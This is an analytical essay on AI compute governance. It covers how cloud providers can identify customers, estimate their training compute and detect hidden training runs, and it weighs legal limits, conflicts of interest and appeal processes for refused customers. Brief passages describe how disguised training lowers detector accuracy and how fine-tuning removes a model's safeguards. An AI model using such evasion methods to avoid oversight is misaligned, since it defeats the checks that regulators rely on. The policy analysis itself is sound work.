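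## What compute providers can know about a customer's work

Apart from its exception for recommender systems, the remote-access rule doesn't depend on what a customer does with the chips. That suits compute providers, because a customer's purpose is much harder to establish than its name or how many chip-hours it uses. The table, based largely on *Governing Through the Cloud*, shows what a firm renting out raw computing power can learn at each level.

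| Question | Already recorded | Needs new effort | Needs the customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Ultimate owners, and the tenants behind a reseller | Very little |
| How much computing does it use, and in what pattern? | Type and number of chips, hours, power, network traffic | Detailed readings from each chip, and software to interpret them | Size of the model and amount of training data |
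| What is the computing for? | At most, what the customer told the sales team | Comparing the stated purpose with the pattern of use | Code, training data and test results |

### Owners, shell companies and resellers

Providers also record the language of a customer's devices and the places its staff log in from, but these are weak clues. It proves nothing if the Singapore company's engineers set their devices to Chinese and work Shanghai office hours, because many Singaporeans speak Chinese and the two cities share a time zone. Customers can also falsify much of this information.

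Finding the owner takes more work, but a large contract can cover the cost. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky customers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that compute providers may need to do the same. A $20,000 report would cost less than 0.1% of the Singapore company's $26 million contract. It might show that the company has a parent in Hong Kong, which counts as part of China under American export controls, according to Morrison Foerster. Or it might lead only to a holding company whose owners appear in no public register. The provider still wouldn't know who the owner was, but it would know that somebody had hidden the owner, which is a good reason to refuse a contract of this size.

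A data-centre owner may know only the reseller it rents to, and if there is a second reseller in the chain, the first doesn't know the customer's name either. But the owner can see traffic on its own network, and machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. If all 4,000 chips rented by a reseller exchange data this way, the reseller probably has one very large tenant rather than forty small ones, and the owner can ask who that tenant is. The owner could also require by contract that the reseller name any tenant above a certain size. Resellers might object that the owner could use the names to steal their customers. They could give the names to an independent auditor instead, though somebody would then have to match them with the owner's usage records.

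### Estimating the amount of computing

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done from the number of chips, the hours of use, each chip's top speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The first two figures are on the bill. For the Singapore company, with H200 chips and 40% utilisation, the earlier estimate comes from this sum:

4,000 chips × 2,160 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989.5 trillion operations a second × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

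Utilisation is the least certain figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Singapore company would exceed that threshold only if its utilisation was above about 32.5%. *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes 34% in one example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example in which 370,000 hours on H100 chips produced 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies about 49%. A provider can narrow the range by reading the counters built into the chips. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

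Estimates of a customer's compute also depend on the assumed speed of the chips. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for ninety days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the calculation uses the H100's top speed for 16-bit numbers, which is the same as the H200's, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation. Both chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the bill doesn't show whether a customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

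The result is also an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run. A customer that uses a third of its chip-hours for experiments has two-thirds left for its main model. *Training compute thresholds*, a study written for the EU's AI Act, describes a second method, based on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). In another of the official examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations.

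A provider can't see those two numbers, but it can ask the customer for them and compare the answer with the bill. If the customer paid for enough capacity to do ten times the computing it declared, the provider can ask what the rest was for.

### Telling training from other work

Training follows a recognisable cycle. The chips process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model, and exchange the results before starting the next batch. In a large run each cycle often takes about a second, and power use rises and falls with it. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as processing the data. Running a finished model, known as inference, skips the adjustment step.

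Software can learn to recognise these differences. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites earlier research that reached 95% accuracy in classifying AI work across ten types of model, but warns that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a wider range, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip in machines with up to eight chips. Their software took nine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, without access to the customer's code or data. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the training in ways new to the software.

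Even a 3% error rate limits how a provider should act on the software's results. Suppose 1,000 large customers say they aren't training models, but five are. The software would probably flag all five, along with about 30 honest customers. A provider can easily question 35 customers, but if it cut them all off, six out of seven would be innocent. If it applied the software to a million small jobs, it would get about 30,000 false alarms.

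Rahman and Tajdari assume that the provider controls the operating system on its machines. A customer that rents a bare machine installs its own operating system, so the provider may need to measure the machine's activity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. Their software used 930 five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

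A meter on the whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, but it tested the method only on simulated data. The method detects a rhythm in the building's power use, so other machines with a similar cycle would also set it off.

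None of these three studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Large runs may be easier to recognise, since Rahman and Tajdari's software detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that was spread over several chips. The traffic between chips gave the software more data. But a result from eight chips may not hold for 4,000 chips in a real data centre, which runs many jobs at once.

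*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring and control by how ready they are. Billing records were ready in April 2026, as was software for classifying work when customers cooperate. On-chip meters designed to resist tampering still needed 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites. A law that applies to providers today therefore has to rely on bills, network records and power readings.

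### Why purpose is the hardest to establish

A compute provider might not be able to tell how a customer will use a model, even if it read everything the customer stored and ran. Suppose two companies each rent 4,000 chips for ninety days to train models that find security flaws in software. One will sell its model to firms that want to repair their own programs, and the other will use its model to break into other people's programs. Their bills, power readings and network traffic could be identical, and much of their code and training data could be the same too.

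Comparing a customer's compute use with its stated purpose can reveal a false claim only if the real work produces a different pattern of use. The comparison could expose a customer that falsely claims to run a chatbot service, but it would almost never expose one that describes a military model as a medical one.

Harmful uses are even harder to identify in smaller jobs. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, might take eight chips for a day, or 192 chip-hours. At three dollars per chip-hour, that costs $576. The Singapore company's contract would cover 45,000 such jobs, and a harmful one would look much like the rest.

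Inference can also make a model more capable, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked Order 14110 count only training. Identity checks are also harder to apply to inference, because customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated, instead of signing one large contract.

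A provider that hosts the finished model is better placed to know what customers are doing, because it runs the software and may be able to read what they ask. Ansari examined 20 methods of monitoring and controlling inference, and 15 of them use technology that major companies already have in production. But Ansari judged none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and a customer that fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards. These methods would be of little use to a firm that rents out bare machines.

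### Encryption, promises and disclosure law

The largest providers have deliberately limited what they can see. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data. Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can also keep the keys, so the provider cannot read the files. All three also sell confidential computing, which extends this protection to data that chips are processing.

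Contracts also limit what providers can learn about a customer's work. Amazon promises not to use customers' content without their consent and to disclose it only when the law requires. Microsoft's staff have no access to customer data by default. Google's terms are looser, and let it process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. These promises help providers attract customers, since an AI developer is unlikely to put its most valuable model on machines whose owner might read it, particularly if the owner also builds AI models. The promises also constrain providers in practice. When Microsoft reviewed Unit 8200's account, it relied on its own business records instead of the customer's content.

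Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. It would verify only the facts that someone had thought to ask about. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes this approach as promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may tell the government about its customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Salgado and Litt (2024) argue in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the AI reports BIS proposed in 2024 conflicted with the Act. BIS relied on a general emergency-powers law from the 1970s, which Salgado and Litt think can't override the more specific 1986 Act. BIS didn't address the conflict. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the Act requires a warrant for the contents of conversations with AI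 models. The Act doesn't stop a provider from refusing a suspicious customer.

### Lu's constitutional argument

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable government searches, also limits what a law could make providers look for. It doesn't normally apply to a search that a company makes for its own reasons, but it can if the company acts as the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about sexual images of children. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for such images, because the law required it to report what it found but not to look. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks that BIS's 2024 proposal, which required reports only of training that a provider knew about, would not have turned providers into government agents, but a duty to search customers' training data probably would.

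Lu distinguishes usage records from content. American courts have long held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as the numbers they dial. A customer's chip-hours probably fall under this rule, but encrypted files probably don't, because the customer has taken steps to keep the provider from reading them. The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Amendment has never protected. Lu cites the reply that a reader can learn a language but can't guess a key.

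The Supreme Court has since weakened the rule about third parties. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's location records from Google, even though he had agreed to let Google collect them. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the case casts serious doubt on the rule for digital information in general. A company's chip-hours reveal much less about anyone's private life than a person's movements do, so Lu's conclusion about usage records probably still holds, though it is less certain than it was in 2025.

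The First Amendment argument concerns the providers' own rights. The government can't normally force people to speak, but it can require businesses to disclose plain facts if the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks a requirement to report how many chips a customer used and when would pass this test. A requirement to report whether a model could help criminals is more doubtful, because it calls for an opinion. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its customers' encryption would be compelled speech, since American law treats some computer code as expression. This is the most ambitious part of the argument, and a court might well see such software as a tool rather than a statement.

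The Fourth Amendment argument may not help the customers that American officials worry about most. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Amendment didn't cover a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico. A Chinese-owned company renting machines in Malaysia would find it very hard to overcome that decision. American customers would have a much stronger claim.

Under Lu's reading of *Miller*, the safest law constitutionally is one that requires providers to report only what they already know. But such a law gives providers a reason not to look. Requiring them to search customers' files would remove that reason, but that requirement is the most likely to be struck down.

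### Counting without reading

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer most of these objections well by pointing out that a provider can count chip-hours without opening a file. In a scheme that Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim, the provider would keep a running total for each customer and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 40% utilisation, the Singapore company would reach half the threshold after about 37 days and the full threshold after about 73. The provider could predict this before the first day, because the order is for 4,000 chips for ninety days.

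This method still works when customers encrypt their data, because the provider knows how many machines it has switched on and for whom. It also avoids most of Lu's objections, because it uses records that providers already keep for their own business and doesn't require them to judge the model.

Measuring how much compute customers use lets a provider enforce only rules about quantity. A provider can enforce a cap on rentals by subsidiaries of Chinese companies if it knows each customer's name, owner and total usage. If the law instead bans training a model for cyberattacks, total usage shows only which customers have enough compute to be worth asking about.

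### What a provider could fairly be blamed for missing

A provider has the least excuse for missing what its own usage records show. If the Singapore company crosses a legal threshold and the provider never adds up its billed usage, a fine is fair even without proof of carelessness. A fine is also fair if the provider never asked who owned a customer spending $26 million. If it did ask and received convincing forgeries, blaming it would be as unfair as fining an airline for accepting a forged passport that no check-in agent could have spotted.

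The pattern of use supports a more limited duty. A provider that sees a supposed chatbot service behave like a training run for weeks should ask the customer why, and could fairly be blamed for not asking. It shouldn't be liable merely because its software failed to flag such a run, at least until someone has tested such software on large commercial clusters.

When a reseller is involved, each company should be responsible for what it is in a position to know. The reseller should be responsible for establishing the tenant's name and ownership, and the data-centre owner for measuring the total compute used and asking who is behind it when thousands of chips are plainly working on one job. If the reseller then lies convincingly, it should bear the blame.

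A firm that only rents out machines can't fairly be blamed for missing a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking run, or one bad fine-tuning job among thousands, unless the customer revealed its plans or someone else gave a specific warning. A firm that trains or hosts the model for the customer could reasonably be required to act on obvious misuse that its own systems flag, but a general duty to read everything its customers write would raise all the privacy objections again.

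## Whether a provider's refusal would stop the wrong

Suppose the provider discovers that the Singapore company has a barred parent and cancels the contract. Under Kraakman's conditions, the provider should be liable only if such refusals prevent the wrong and providers will make them even when doing so hurts their business. Compute providers often meet only one of these conditions, because the customers that would find it hardest to replace a provider are usually the ones whose business it most needs.

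### Where a refused customer could go

Other firms own plenty of chips. The research institute Epoch AI measures AI computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by then at roughly 20 million. The remaining owners, including specialised AI clouds, AI developers and Chinese companies, therefore had nearly six million between them, far more than the 4,000 the Singapore company needs.

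Most of those chips are in use, however, so a refused customer has to find spare ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. While the shortage lasts, a refused customer may have to wait or pay much more. If it ends, providers will have idle machines to rent out, and a refusal will do less to stop the wrong.

Established businesses would find it hard to move, though the Singapore company has far less to rebuild. Zoboli estimates that the three largest American clouds take 65% to 70% of cloud infrastructure revenue in Europe, while the combined share of European providers has fallen from about 26% in 2017 to between 13% and 15%. Britain's competition authority found that customers very rarely switch between public clouds, because they have built their software and trained their staff around one of them.

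Going abroad has become easier. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which Nvidia chips six large American and Chinese clouds offered at 187 locations (*Compute North vs. Compute South*). Only nine locations had the H100, then the newest, and eight of those were in the United States. The count left out smaller clouds and private data centres, and advanced chips have since spread to many more countries. The November rule applies to American chips abroad, but it doesn't cover a Chinese cloud running Chinese chips. Curl and Rozenshtein expect effective controls to also encourage other countries to build their own clouds, partly to escape American oversight.

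A customer with enough money could build its own data centre. The Singapore company would pay about $120 million for its chips alone, compared with $26 million to rent them. Building would also take time. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, though it later cut this to weeks, and a newcomer would probably be slower. A company barred by export controls might also be refused by the chip seller.

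Some of the largest AI developers already own their machines, so no outside provider can refuse them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Who owns them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Almost entirely its cloud suppliers |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Almost entirely its cloud suppliers |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly xAI |
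| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4 million in operation | Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | An uncertain share of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly Meta |

Refusal would be decisive against OpenAI or Anthropic, because nobody has a million idle chips to offer them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's own Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025, so Amazon alone could set Anthropic back badly. One provider's refusal would probably delay the Singapore company by weeks or months. It would hardly delay a hacker who needs a few ordinary servers, or someone fine-tuning a model on eight chips for a day.

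### Getting the same model from less computing

A refused customer could also make do with fewer chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. Public estimates of how much computing Claude models needed had typically been too high.

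Order 14110 and SB 1047 set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, so a provider could have counted every customer's operations correctly and still had no duty to look at most of the Claude models of 2026.

Part of the explanation is that developers now improve models a great deal after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at prediction after pretraining. Their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This stage also uses computing, and Kaplan's figure includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

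The discussion began with the worry that Kaplan's disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the strongest Claude models may well have needed more compute. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, a threshold of 10²⁶ could still cover them. Nesov also guessed that new methods had made training about three times as efficient in 2026.

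That guess is uncertain, but it shows how quickly a threshold could become useless. Running 10²⁶ operations in ninety days takes about 32,500 H200 chips at 40% utilisation and $210 million in rent. If training became three times as efficient every year, an equally capable model would cost about $23 million after two years, less than the Singapore company's contract. After six years it would cost less than $300,000, and a check on every customer spending that much would cover many ordinary businesses.

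Lawmakers could lower the threshold as methods improve, as Egan and Heim proposed. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold at about one-hundredth of what leading models use. Based on Kaplan's figures, the gap appears much smaller for most Claude models. Sacks's objection may be fair if the threshold triggers expensive safety tests, but it is weak against a customer check, because renting enough compute to reach 10²⁵ operations in ninety days would still cost about $21 million.

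A limit on how many chips a customer can use at once, like the one in the November rule, should last longer. A customer with 750 H200s, just below that limit, would need nearly eleven years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But after two years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about fourteen months.

How much such a delay is worth depends on the wrong. A delay keeps a rival country's companies behind for as long as the leaders keep improving. But if the aim is to stop anyone from having a model that can help build a biological weapon, a delay only gives people time to prepare, since the delayed model will be just as capable.

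Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits with the rest of the statement, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. Refusal may therefore do more to stop a company from inventing new methods than from copying published ones. The importance of experiments also suggests that a law should count all the compute a customer uses. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments of 10²³ operations each uses as much compute as one run of 10²⁶, but a 10²⁶ threshold for single runs would not cover those experiments.

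### Customers that providers can't afford to lose

Several cloud firms own stakes in the developers they would have to refuse. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. Court filings made public earlier that year showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Those percentages have probably changed since, because both developers have raised more money.

A provider's stake in a customer can matter more to it than the customer's fees. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on that investment in the third quarter of 2025, while Anthropic reportedly paid all its cloud suppliers a total of $6.8 billion in the whole year. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose Anthropic's fees and much of the value of its stake.

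Owning shares in a developer can give a provider reason to be strict, since it loses money if the developer causes a disaster. It may also be able to insist on changes before anything goes wrong. But it has good reason to deal with suspected wrongdoing privately, because a report to the authorities could lower the share price even if the developer turned out to be innocent.

Cloud firms also earn money when they sell the developers' models to their own customers. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic paid them $360 million in 2025 as their share of such sales, about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft used to pass on to OpenAI 20% of its revenue from hosting OpenAI's models, but has kept all of that revenue since April 2026. A provider that refused to serve such a developer would be cutting off the supplier of one of its own products.

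Smaller cloud providers depend more on the rent their customers pay. In its prospectus of March 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, and its two largest customers together 77%. It has since added large contracts with Meta and Anthropic, so it probably depends less on Microsoft now, but losing any one of these customers could still leave it with expensive machines and the loans it took out to buy them. By contrast, an audit firm that lost Enron as a client would still have had thousands of others.

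Chip sellers also depend on large AI companies. Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one AI company "contributed to a meaningful amount of our revenue" by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI. Nvidia could therefore also lose revenue if a cloud provider refused to serve that company.

Cloud providers may come to depend more on their largest AI customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. That pace may not last, but a provider that sold most of its capacity to two customers would find it very hard to refuse either.

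### Refusing a competitor

Providers may also be too willing to refuse, because several of them build models that compete with their customers'. Google rents chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind develops its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

Suppose a cloud firm makes $100 million a month by renting chips to a developer whose next model would take $150 million a month in profit from the firm's own AI business. The firm would gain $50 million a month by cutting the developer off. Its contract normally prevents this, since the developer could sue for far more. But if a new law protected any refusal made in the name of safety, the firm could use a safety concern as a pretext to cut the developer off the week before the launch and owe nothing.

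A cloud provider could do this without lying, by applying a vague safety rule more strictly to its competitor than to its own researchers. Its staff might sincerely believe they were being careful. The provider would also learn from the checks when a competitor was starting a large training run and how many chips the run used, unless the law kept that information from the people who build the provider's models.

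Providers that abuse such a duty risk losing rent and reputation. xAI would lose up to $15 billion a year by turning Anthropic away, and other developers would hesitate to rent from a cloud that had dropped a competitor on a pretext. These risks deter abuse least when the competing model looks likely to be very successful. The EU's Digital Markets Act might help against designated clouds that favour their own products, but a safety law that overrode it would remove that protection.

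### Are a few large gatekeepers better than many?

Concentrated ownership of AI chips makes supervision easier. A regulator could station inspectors at each of the five largest owners, which it could never do at hundreds of small hosts. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the largest cloud providers are headquartered in the United States, so American officials can reach them more easily than the chip supply chain, which is spread over several allied countries.

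A wrongdoer has fewer chances when there are fewer providers. Suppose every provider has to screen customers, and each has an independent 80% chance of recognising a barred shell company. A company that tries every provider has a 49% chance of getting past at least one if there are three, and a 99% chance if there are twenty. A duty on every provider is therefore not enough by itself, even if all of them obey it.

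A few large gatekeepers may be too closely tied to their biggest customers to refuse them, and powerful enough to ruin smaller ones. This objection is strongest for customers like OpenAI and Anthropic, and much weaker for the Singapore company, because a large cloud provider could easily forgo $26 million, owns no shares in the company and doesn't compete with it. Lawmakers could reasonably trust large providers to refuse medium-sized customers on clear grounds such as ownership, and leave decisions about the largest developers to a public body.

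Sharing information would do more than adding gatekeepers. If the first provider to recognise the shell company could warn all the others, the company's chance of getting through would fall to 20%, however many providers there were. But sharing would also spread mistakes, so a lawful company that one provider wrongly refused could be shut out of the whole market, when it would otherwise have gone to another provider.

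### Letting a public authority decide

A public authority could keep the shared record and decide whether to refuse the customer. Providers would collect the facts and face fines for failing to. A provider's stake in a developer, or its rivalry with one, would then matter much less. The provider could still withhold or exaggerate facts, so the authority would need the power to inspect its records.

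An authority may take weeks over a decision that a provider could carry out in minutes, and Curl and Rozenshtein's warning about officials who punish disfavoured companies applies fully to it. One compromise would let a provider suspend a customer for three days in an emergency, after which service would resume unless the authority confirmed the suspension. If the suspension were a mistake, the Singapore company would lose a thirtieth of its computing time. Anthropic would waste over $120 million in rent on the xAI machines at the contract's maximum price, so the law should probably require the authority's approval first except where lives are in danger.

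The authority could also order a partial cut-off. If the problem is a training run, the provider could stop the machines doing the training and keep running the ones that serve the developer's existing customers. That would spare thousands of innocent businesses that use the developer's models. It would also make the order more credible, because no government would lightly shut down a service that so many people rely on.

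### Appeals for refused customers

The customer needs a way to challenge the decision, whoever makes it. The customer should receive the reasons promptly and be able to respond to someone independent of both the provider and any officials who made the decision. A company wrongly identified as Chinese-owned could often correct the mistake by producing its share register, but only if it knew the reason for the decision.

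Giving reasons can also help a wrongdoer, who may learn which payment or document raised suspicion. A bank can keep its suspicions secret, but a company that loses access to its cloud machines already knows that someone suspects it. If some of the evidence must stay secret, the reviewer could see all of the evidence and give the customer a summary. British courts already use security-cleared lawyers to challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who can't see it.

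The grounds for refusal affect how useful an appeal can be. A reviewer can decide whether a company has a parent in Shanghai, but would struggle to decide whether a provider was right to find a project "unsafe". The law should protect providers from damages only for refusals that the authority orders or that rest on a ground it lists. A provider that used safety as a pretext to refuse a competitor would then still be liable for breaking its contract.

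The speed of an appeal matters as much as its fairness. At the assumed rent, leaving 4,000 chips idle costs $288,000 a day, so holding them for the customer during a two-week appeal would cost about $4 million. If the provider rented them to someone else, the customer might win the appeal and find no chips available. The law could require the provider to offer a successful customer the next suitable chips at the original price, and require the state to pay for the delay if its officials caused the mistake.
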